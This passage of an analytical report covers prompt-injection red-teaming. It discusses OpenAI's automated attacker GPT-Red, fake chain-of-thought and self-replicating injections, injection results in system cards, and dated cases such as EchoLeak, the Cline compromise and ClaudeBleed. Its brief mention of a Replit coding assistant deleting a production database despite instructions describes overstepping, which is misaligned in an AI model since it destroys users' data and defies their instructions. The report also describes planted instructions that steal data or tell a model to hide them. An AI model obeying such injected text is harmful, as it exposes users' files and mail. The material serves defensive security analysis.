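In another test, GPT-Red attacked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in ten data-theft scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. It could choose which scenario to attack next and apply what it had learned from the others. Untrained GPT-5.5 had the same setup. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on harder ones. GPT-Red also used fewer tokens. Each attacker had three runs. The Codex agent used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, so the test is more useful for comparing the attackers than for measuring the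 risk of OpenAI's best products.

### New kinds of attack

An early version of GPT-Red, an automated attacker, discovered a new kind of injection in which the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning. OpenAI calls these fake chain-of-thought attacks. According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a collection of such attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently discovered the same kind of attack in their work on role confusion. OpenAI therefore had at most a short lead over outside researchers, and criminals could have found the attack too. Such a lead protects users only if the fix reaches them before someone else finds the weakness.

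GPT-Red later found injections that copy themselves. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the discovery to 27 June and OpenAI's publication of it to 25 September. In one example, an agent replying to an email copied the whole message, including the injection, into its reply. If the recipient also used an agent, that agent might do the same. OpenAI demonstrated copying by single agents, not a chain of them, and saw no effect outside its simulations. It has since made self-copying one of GPT-Red's training goals so that future models learn to resist it.

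NIST's 2025 taxonomy had already described a prompt injection that makes an email assistant spread it to the user's contacts, although OpenAI calls this type of attack new. GPT-Red's contribution was to find versions that worked on recent models through email, files, code comments and Slack. The injected text can also be copied when the assistant hasn't been hijacked, because many mail programs quote the original message in every reply.

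### How far the robustness extends

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three versions, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI says that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that the gain didn't come from refusing legitimate requests.

The 0.05% rate is a poor guide to the risk for an email assistant, where the main danger is indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an indirect success rate of 3.77% for Sol, about 75 times as high, and warns that these percentages are not the chance of a breach in production. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the rate as the number of successful attacks divided by all queries to the defender, so it depends on how GPT-Red searches. Extra failed queries lower the rate even if GPT-Red breaks just as many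 scenarios.

Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and tasks they had kept out of its training. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back some sets of tasks, including all those in which an agent writes code. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests, and errors in the labels and scoring account for some of the failures. The model had clearly learned something general, but it was far less robust here than one would expect from the 0.05% figure.

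All of those attacks came from GPT-Red. Another attacker may use techniques that GPT-Red never learned, which GPT-5.6 would not have been trained to resist. Since GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, it may also share blind spots with the models it tests. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine defenders and found signs that its attacks were specialised, as those that succeeded on one defender often failed on the others.

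Wallace and colleagues reran the human attacks from the 2025 arena on GPT-5.6, and none worked. But the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark, which draws on newer rounds of the arena, still succeeded fairly often. The benchmark also ranks the three versions in the opposite order from GPT-Red.

| Model | GPT-Red: successes per query, indirect injection | Gray Swan, July 2026: at least one success in 15 attempts |
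|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The differences in the GPT-Red column are small and may be chance, but Gray Swan's are hard to attribute to chance. A company that saw only GPT-Red's results would have no security reason to avoid Luna, the cheapest version. One possible explanation for the reversed order is that all three versions learned to recognise GPT-Red's style, while Sol is better at judging unfamiliar attacks. The tests' different scenarios and measures may also contribute.

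OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on image-based attacks, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks. Multi-turn attacks matter for public chatbots because Cisco found them far more effective than single prompts against the earlier GPT-5.4. Image-based attacks matter for agents that operate a computer from screenshots. OpenAI plans to extend the training to these areas and says it will keep using human and third-party red-teaming, other safeguards and live monitoring alongside GPT-Red.

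### Injection results in recent system cards

Developers publish injection test results in system cards, but the tests differ in who attacks, what counts as an attempt and whether safeguards are on. The choice of attacker can matter most. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports a perfect score for GPT-5.5 on a fixed set of known attacks through connectors, which link the model to services such as email. But GPT-Red found attacks that worked on GPT-5.5, though they may not have used connectors.

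OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, drops that test and a similar one for search and function-calling because recent models score too well on them. It reports two newer results:

- **GPT-Red:** the success rate of indirect injections fell from 3.77% per query for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate for direct injections was 0.01%.
- **Gray Swan:** on 1,810 attacks from the 2026 arenas, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

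Astra improved much more against GPT-Red than against Gray Swan's attacks. GPT-Red's success rate fell about 18-fold. If Gray Swan's attempts were independent, its figures would correspond to a success rate per attempt of about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a fall of about 3.5-fold. Real attempts aren't independent, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large. Some of Astra's new resistance therefore seems specific to GPT-Red. The rest carries over to attacks from other sources, which benefits users. However, Gray Swan's attacks were a stored set that nobody had developed specifically for Astra.

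OpenAI checks for this problem better in its fixed jailbreak tests, where it generated half of the prompts with an attacker that had produced no training data for Astra. A similar split in the injection tests would show directly how much of the improvement depends on GPT-Red.

Anthropic's cards report attack results both with and without safeguards around the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent in May 2026 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, both with extended reasoning on. With reasoning off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. On the same test, attacks on the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50.7% of the time without safeguards. A company that runs the model with its own software may not have all of Anthropic's safeguards, so it should check which results apply to its setup.

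Safeguards can also look weaker when an attacker keeps trying. VentureBeat reports that in the February test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, the attack success rate without safeguards rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

These numbers can't be used to rank OpenAI against Anthropic. OpenAI's 0.21% comes from its own attacker and counts every query, while Anthropic's 31.5% comes from a browser test with different attacks. Gray Swan's benchmark is better for comparing models because it runs the same attacks on every model, but its results are comparable only within one version. Sol's result was 20.0% in July and 27.0% in the September card, after the benchmark changed.

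### What a company without a laboratory can run

Few companies could train anything like GPT-Red. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 card that the automated search for universal jailbreaks alone used over 700,000 hours of GPU time. But GPT-5.5's results in the arena show that the attack loop can work without special training.

A company can test the email assistant by reusing the private copy and marked files from its manual red-team test and having a model write the attacks. A tool such as Microsoft's PyRIT can automate the process. The attacking model can work from the assistant's written output alone, as in Google's third method. The company can also give it the trace of each failed attempt, which shows how far the attack got and includes more than an outsider would see.

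An automated red-teaming run may be fairly cheap. If the company tests 40 scenarios with up to 100 tries each, and each try costs 20 cents for the attacker and the target together, the run costs at most $800. A hundred tries would have been more than enough for many of the agents that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025, but breaking the most resistant models of late 2026 will probably take more.

Some hosted models may refuse to write attacks, just as some refused to analyse attack logs for Hugging Face. OpenAI avoided refusals in some of its experiments by using an internal model trained only to be helpful. Other companies can try an open-weight model, and should check that their contracts with the model's provider allow this kind of testing.

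The company can use a few of OpenAI's methods without special resources. It can let the attacking model apply what it learned in one scenario to the next, and it can use two or three different models, since a single one may keep repeating the same tricks. Its testers can also suggest approaches to the models. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red responds well to examples and general guidance, and a model not trained for red-teaming would probably benefit too. If the company uses some of the successful attacks to tune a filter, it should hold back the strongest ones to test the filter.

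A company that rents its model usually can't retrain it as OpenAI did with Atlas. It can report an attack to the provider, but it has to make its own fixes in the application, with filters, tool limits or confirmation screens.

The loop may find nothing even when there are serious weaknesses that a better attacker could find. This happened when GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder data-theft scenarios.

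## Whether testers or attackers found weaknesses first

Competitions and automated attackers show that testers can find many injection weaknesses. Whether this protects anyone depends on when a tester found each weakness, when the company fixed it, and when somebody first attacked it. On that basis, weaknesses in products already in use fall into four groups:

- **Fixed first:** a tester found the weakness, and the company fixed it before any known attack.
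- **Attacked before the fix:** a tester found it, but an attacker used it before the company had fixed it.
- **Attackers first:** an attacker used it before any tester is known to have found it.
- **Order unknown:** an important date is missing, or the weakness was still open at the last report.

Testers here include outside researchers who choose a product themselves and report what they find to its maker. Most published cases come from these researchers, and few from companies' own red teams.

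### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. EchoLeak was a weakness that let an outsider steal some of that material by sending an employee one email. The attack worked once the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to read the email, even if they never clicked on anything.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the work of Aim Labs, the Aim Security research team that found it. The attack had to get past several safeguards. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because it read like an ordinary business request. Copilot's filter for outside links did not catch links written in one particular format. The chat window loaded images automatically, so data could be sent out without the user clicking anything. A browser rule blocked images from unknown websites but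 allowed a Microsoft service that would pass the request on. Apart from the classifier's miss, these are faults in ordinary web software, and fixing any one of them would probably have stopped this version of the attack.

Aim Labs built a working attack on Copilot and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed them on its own servers in May. Aim Labs and Microsoft made the weakness public on 11 June, and Microsoft said it had no evidence of real attacks. The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* puts the full repair at five months, about a month longer than the time from January to May.

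EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Its entry, as shown in the GCVE database (2025), confirms the publication date but gives no date for the fix. Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity 9.3 out of 10. Three days after publication, CISA recorded exploitation as "none".

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It affected a real product, but only testers are known to have used it, so it belongs in the fixed-first group. Someone outside Microsoft reported the weakness, even though the company has one of the most experienced AI red teams. Reddy and Gujral don't say whether that team already knew about it.

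### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installs. In December 2025, its developers added an AI agent to sort the bug reports and requests that anyone can file on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code. The agent could run commands, and its prompt included the title of each report. In *Post-mortem*, the company's account, Rizwan (2026) compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands on the system where the agent ran. An attacker who hijacked the agent could plant files in storage it shared with Cline's nightly release process, then steal the credentials Cline used to publish software.

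Writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes finding this weakness in late December and trying for weeks to get an answer from the company. The two accounts together give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly releases fail in a way that suggests planted files |
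| 9 February | Khan publishes; within 30 minutes, Cline removes the agent and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have working Cline credentials |
| 11 February | Cline says it has replaced all of them |
| 17 February | Somebody uses a credential that Cline had missed to publish an unauthorised version |

Khan's report reached Cline 30 days before the first signs of an intruder. Cline took 39 days to act, then removed the agent in less than half an hour. More testing wouldn't have helped, because the company already had the information it needed.

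The repair was also incomplete because Cline deleted the wrong credential, then checked a management page that showed no active ones. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours and also installed a legitimate open-source program on users' machines. It contained no malicious code, but the attacker could have used the same access to distribute some.

Nobody has confirmed how the intruder got in. Khan calls the agent the most obvious route, and Rizwan describes the injection weakness as the cause but doesn't say that Cline found the malicious bug report. According to the newsletter article *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the attacker found Khan's test material, which was public before Khan published the findings. Neither Khan nor Rizwan says this. If the article is right, Khan's testing alerted the attacker to the weakness. But the attacker could have found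 it independently, since Cline's configuration was public and the security company Aikido had already described the same kind of mistake.

Publishing software to Cline's users without permission was an attack, whatever the motive. The newsletter describes the attacker as a bug hunter, and Khan had hoped the intruder was another researcher, which fits with the program being harmless.

The EchoLeak weakness in Copilot stayed open for about four months without a known attack, but someone probably attacked Cline's weakness within six weeks. This may be partly because anyone could read Cline's configuration, whereas an attacker had to work out Copilot's defences by trial and error.

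### Four attacks published in July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, groups together four pieces of research on attacks against AI agents, all published within about ten days in July. Only one of them both identifies a weakness in a named product and gives a date for it. The product is Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act in the user's logged-in accounts.

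The security company Manifold found that another browser extension could forge a user's click to start one of nine fixed tasks in Claude for Chrome. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The user had to approve the task unless they had switched on the "Act without asking" mode. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Manifold notified Anthropic on 21 May and that no fix had appeared by 14 July. Its reporters unpacked the current release and confirmed that the flaw was still there. They don't mention any real attack.

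Manifold classes this as indirect prompt injection, which is a stretch because the attacker can only choose among prompts that Anthropic wrote. The victim must also have already installed a malicious or compromised extension.

Anthropic closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, which another security company, LayerX, had named ClaudeBleed. Claude for Chrome trusted any script running on the claude.ai website, so another extension could give Claude any instructions. According to AI Central's *Open Sesame!*, Anthropic released a patch on 6 May, and LayerX got around it within three hours and published its findings the next day. In May, Anthropic also limited outside scripts to the nine fixed tasks.

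ClaudeBleed has no clear fix date. Anthropic told Manifold that the report was being kept open until a complete fix was ready, but someone had marked it resolved before 9 June, and the relevant code was the same in July as in May. A "resolved" label is therefore weak evidence of a repair, as was Cline's mistaken statement of 11 February.

Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026) summarises the other three studies. In one, an email plants false instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where they affect later sessions. This is prompt injection, but the summary names no product and gives no dates for a report or a fix. In another, Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues showed that fewer than ten malicious examples could make a model write insecure code. Unlike prompt injection, that attack works through the examples a model learns from.

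The fourth case comes from PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, which describes six weeks of tracking the connectors that link these assistants to other services, rather than an attack. On average, one of them changed every nine minutes, for example by gaining the ability to write data as well as read it. An assistant that passed a red-team test in the morning could therefore have new abilities by the afternoon, even if the company that tested it changed nothing.

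### Nine cases by date

Other researchers have tested several browser agents at once. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June 2026 that LayerX had tricked agents including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. In August, the security company Zenity showed attacks on five browser agents at the Black Hat conference. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Google was the only one of the five makers to patch every flaw Zenity reported, and paid a $1,000 bounty. The other makers said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, didn't consider them worth fixing or had seen them before.

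The table includes two of Zenity's findings and an earlier LayerX attack on Comet, which Perplexity at first dismissed as having no security impact. It also includes the attack that OpenAI's own automated attacker found in Atlas, and Tenet Security's attack through poisoned logs. A dash means the cited accounts give no date.

| Weakness | Tester | Found | Reported | Fixed | First known attack | Group |
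|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Outside researchers (Aim Labs) | January 2025 | January 2025 | May 2025 | None reported | Fixed first |
| Planted email, Atlas | Own team (OpenAI) | – | Internal | By 22 December 2025 | None reported | Fixed first |
| Calendar invitation, Comet | Outside researchers (Zenity) | – | – | By August 2026 | None reported | Fixed first |
| Several flaws, Gemini in Chrome | Outside researchers, paid a bounty (Zenity) | – | – | By August 2026 | None reported | Fixed first |
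| Bug-sorting agent, Cline | Outside researcher (Khan) | Late December 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 9 February 2026; last credential 17 February | Signs from 31 January 2026 | Attacked before the fix |
| Malicious link, Comet | Outside researchers (LayerX) | – | By October 2025 | – | None reported | Order unknown |
| ClaudeBleed, Claude for Chrome | Outside researchers (LayerX) | Late April 2026 | – | Partly, 6 May 2026 | None reported | Order unknown |
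| Forged click, Claude for Chrome | Outside researchers (Manifold) | – | 21 May 2026 | Not by 14 July 2026 | None reported | Order unknown |
| Poisoned logs read by Claude Code | Outside researchers (Tenet) | – | June 2026 | – | None reported | Order unknown |

Of the nine weaknesses, four were fixed before any attack, one was attacked before the fix, and the order is unknown for the other four. The nine aren't a sample of all injection weaknesses, so they can't be used to estimate how often testing protects users. Among the four fixed first, only EchoLeak has a month for each step. The other three have no discovery date, and SC Media gives only the outcome of Zenity's reports.

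Attackers were not the first to use any of the nine weaknesses. The closest case is the 2025 spying campaign that misused Claude Code, but that was jailbreaking by Willison's definition. Anthropic may also have already known that the attackers' pretext could work.

### Injections in public web pages

Attackers' activity is easiest to observe on the public web, where anyone can look for planted instructions. Google researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages from the English-speaking web, for typical injection phrases. They then used Gemini to assess the purpose of each match and whether it seemed out of place, and reviewed the results by hand. The phrase search alone could not have given a usable count of attacks, because most matches were articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

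Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as an instruction to AI assistants to change their tone. Some site owners wanted to add context to AI summaries, promote their business or keep AI agents away. One page was designed to lure agents to a second page that never finished loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and some told the agent to delete all files on the user's machine. Google judged the malicious ones crude, and the deletion commands unlikely to succeed. Most seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking.

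Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google doesn't give the counts, so the rise could mean dozens of extra pages or thousands. At that rate, the number would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3), but two snapshots are weak evidence for a forecast.

Google measured this rise by counting injections planted in web pages, whether or not an agent read them or any harm followed. The rise is often reported as a rise in attempts, for example in an article from the security company Sophos in SC Media, but an injection becomes an attempt only when an agent reads the page. The attempt succeeds if the agent obeys, and it causes harm only if the agent has access to something worth stealing or damaging.

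Google also roughly compared attackers with testers by looking for advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. It found no significant number, so attackers had apparently not used this research at scale, at least on public pages.

That finding has two limitations. The search relied on familiar phrases, which attacks that resemble social engineering need not contain. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login. An attacker who wants one company's files has more reason to email that company than to plant text on a public page and wait.

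### OWASP's catalogue and criminal tools

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* collects evidence on AI agents. According to Help Net Security, the 2025 edition listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition lists documented vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every risk category. OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories.

The catalogue also counts security advisories for individual projects. The workflow platform n8n has the most, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22, AutoGPT with 15, Dify with 13 and Roo-Code with 11. An advisory announces a weakness but doesn't imply that anyone attacked it. A high count can mean that a product has many flaws, or that many people test it and its maker publishes what they find. A low count can leave out known flaws. By 14 July, The Hacker News had found neither an advisory from Anthropic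 for the forged-click flaw nor an entry for it in the public vulnerability catalogue.

Attackers came before testers in some of OWASP's incidents, but they planted malicious code rather than using prompt injection. The makers of postmark-mcp, a tool that agents can connect to, released fifteen clean versions before adding a line that stole data. In March 2026, attackers used a stolen publishing credential to put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks depend on. Users downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in three hours. In another incident, which involved no attacker, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. A count of agent incidents would therefore greatly overstate the number of prompt injections.

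Criminals also seem to be preparing to use the technique. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they are developing tools to inject instructions into AI agents, which is evidence of intent but not of successful attacks. The Sophos article says that the best-known examples are still researchers' demonstrations and that no large company has suffered a widely understood catastrophe. Sophos sells protection against attacks and has no commercial reason to play them down, so this is fairly good evidence that no such catastrophe has become public.

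### Which cases become public

Testers benefit from publishing the weaknesses they find, since most of those in the table work for security companies, which attract customers by showing that they can break famous products. Attackers benefit from keeping a weakness secret, because it is most useful to them while nobody else knows about it.

The Cline case shows how much the public record depends on an attacker's choices. The attack was documented because somebody contacted Khan and then published a version that anyone could inspect. If the intruder had quietly kept the credentials, the record would contain a few odd failures in the nightly releases and an otherwise successful repair, and most readers would have put the case in the fixed-first group.

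Companies seldom publish the weaknesses they find themselves, which biases the record in the other direction. If a red team finds a weakness before launch and gets it fixed, it doesn't end up in a database. OpenAI says it is discovering new attack strategies internally before they appear in the wild, but it hasn't published a dated list that would let outsiders check this.

The combined error can go in either direction, as an invented example shows. Suppose testers found 30 weaknesses first and attackers found 10 first, so testers were first 75% of the time. If 60% of the testers' cases and 20% of the attackers' cases become public, the public record contains 18 testers' cases and 2 attackers' cases, and testers appear to have been first 90% of the time. If companies keep most of their finds secret and only 10% of the testers' cases become public, with the attackers' rate unchanged, the record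 contains 3 and 2, and the testers' apparent share is 60%. Nobody knows the real publication rates, so the error can't be corrected.

A case can also be in the wrong group because an attack went undetected. If a criminal had used EchoLeak in 2024 without anyone noticing, it would still be grouped with the weaknesses that testers found first.

### What "no known exploitation" depends on

When a company says it knows of no attacks, the value of the statement depends on how likely it was to notice one. If each attack has a probability d of being noticed, and attacks go unnoticed independently, the probability that n attacks all go unnoticed is

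(1 − d)ⁿ

If attackers have used a weakness 20 times and each use had a 50% chance of being detected, the chance that all 20 went undetected is about one in a million. If each use had a 5% chance of being detected, it is 36%. These figures assume each detection is independent, but in practice attacks on the same weakness tend to be missed together. If the log leaves out the one field that would reveal them, none will be detected, and the weakness will have no known exploitation however often attackers use it.

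EchoLeak would have been hard to notice. The planted email told Copilot not to mention the email, and the user would have seen at most a broken image. A log of Copilot's tool calls would have shown searches of mail and files, which Copilot also runs for many ordinary questions. To find a past attack, an investigator would need the text of the email, the text of Copilot's answer, or a record of the request that carried the data out.

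Customers would have had difficulty finding these traces. The fault that left some file access out of Copilot's audit records lasted until August 2025, overlapping with the months when EchoLeak was unpatched. Customers also learned of EchoLeak only in June, after the fix. By then, a company that kept message content for 30 days would have deleted most or all of the relevant records. Microsoft has server records that its customers lack, so its statement may be based on better evidence, but Reddy and Gujral don't report which records it searched or how far back.

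Rizwan says that Cline checked every release on four distribution channels from 21 December to 17 February, and that on one of them, npm, it also compared each file in the packages from the original exposure period with the source code. This is strong evidence that the release on 17 February was the only unauthorised one. The checks reveal little about whether credentials were stolen, since an attacker can copy one without releasing anything. Cline had correctly reported on 11 February that it found no unauthorised releases, but six days later somebody used a credential it had missed to publish one.

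Information from the attacker's side can fill some gaps in a company's own records. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected their systems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Criminals don't send such notices, so a company's statement that it knows of no exploitation is most useful when the company also says which records it searched, for what period and for what signs.

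### Measuring the overlap

A company with good logs could measure how well its testers keep up with attackers. It would list the weaknesses its testers have found and those attackers have used against it, then count how many are on both lists.

As an invented example, suppose testers know of 40 weaknesses, attackers have used 20, and 10 are on both lists. The testers knew of half the weaknesses that attackers used, and attackers used a quarter of those the testers knew of. The first figure matters more because it estimates the red team's recall on weaknesses that real attackers use. It is imprecise because the attackers' list has only 20 weaknesses, which gives a 95% interval of about 27% to 73%.

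Knowing half of the weaknesses doesn't mean preventing half of the attacks. The company also needs the date when a tester found each weakness, the date of the fix and the date of the first attack. The 20 weaknesses that attackers used might divide like this:

| What happened | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Testers never found it | 10 |
| Testers found it after the first attack | 3 |
| Testers found it before the first attack, but the fix came later | 3 |
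| The fix came before the first attack | 4 |

Testers found the weakness first in seven of the 20 cases (35%), and the company was ready in four (20%). Cline's weakness would belong in the third row. A company that reported only the 50% overlap would make its red-teaming look much more protective than it was.

The logs contain failed attacks on the four weaknesses that were fixed in time. To check whether the fixes stopped these attacks, testers can replay them on a private copy of the old version. If an attack works there and fails on the current version, the fix probably prevented harm. If it fails on both, the attack was ineffective even without the fix.

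The company should also note when each weakness became public. Attacks that begin only after a tester publishes may be copies, so blocking them doesn't show that the tester found the weakness before an independent attacker did. The measure can also miss testers' successes, because an attacker who practises on a private account, finds that an attack no longer works and gives up may never appear in the logs as an attacker.

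The result depends heavily on what counts as the same weakness. The testers' and attackers' lists will overlap almost completely if "the assistant obeys text in emails" is one weakness, but hardly at all if every wording is a separate one. A sensible middle course is to match weaknesses by where the text entered, which tool or permission the attacker misused and which safeguard failed. The people matching them shouldn't see the discovery dates, which could influence borderline decisions.

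The fix date should be when the repair had reached all users and passed a retest, not when somebody closed the report. Each record also needs the exact product version. In OWASP's survey of 53 agent projects, seven released updates at least daily, so "last week's version" could refer to several releases.

The most serious difficulty is that the attackers' list contains only attacks that somebody noticed. Security teams often set their detectors to look for weaknesses testers have found, so they are more likely to notice attacks that use those weaknesses, which makes the overlap look larger than it is. To reduce this bias, the company can review a random sample of sessions by hand and follow up users' complaints, because neither depends on the detector's settings. But when attacks are rare, a random sample has to be very large to contain any.

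None of the cases or studies discussed here compares when testers and attackers found weaknesses. Google's search for researchers' published prompts comes closest, but it covers text on web pages, not attacks on a product, and it doesn't include fix dates. Some browser makers told Zenity that they had already seen some of the flaws it found, but perhaps only because other testers had found them.

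The large AI developers are probably in the best position to measure whether testers or attackers found weaknesses first. OpenAI says it can feed techniques it observes in real attacks into its automated attacker, so checking whether that tool had already found them would be a small extra step. OpenAI could then publish how many techniques each side found first, and by how long, without revealing the text of any attack.
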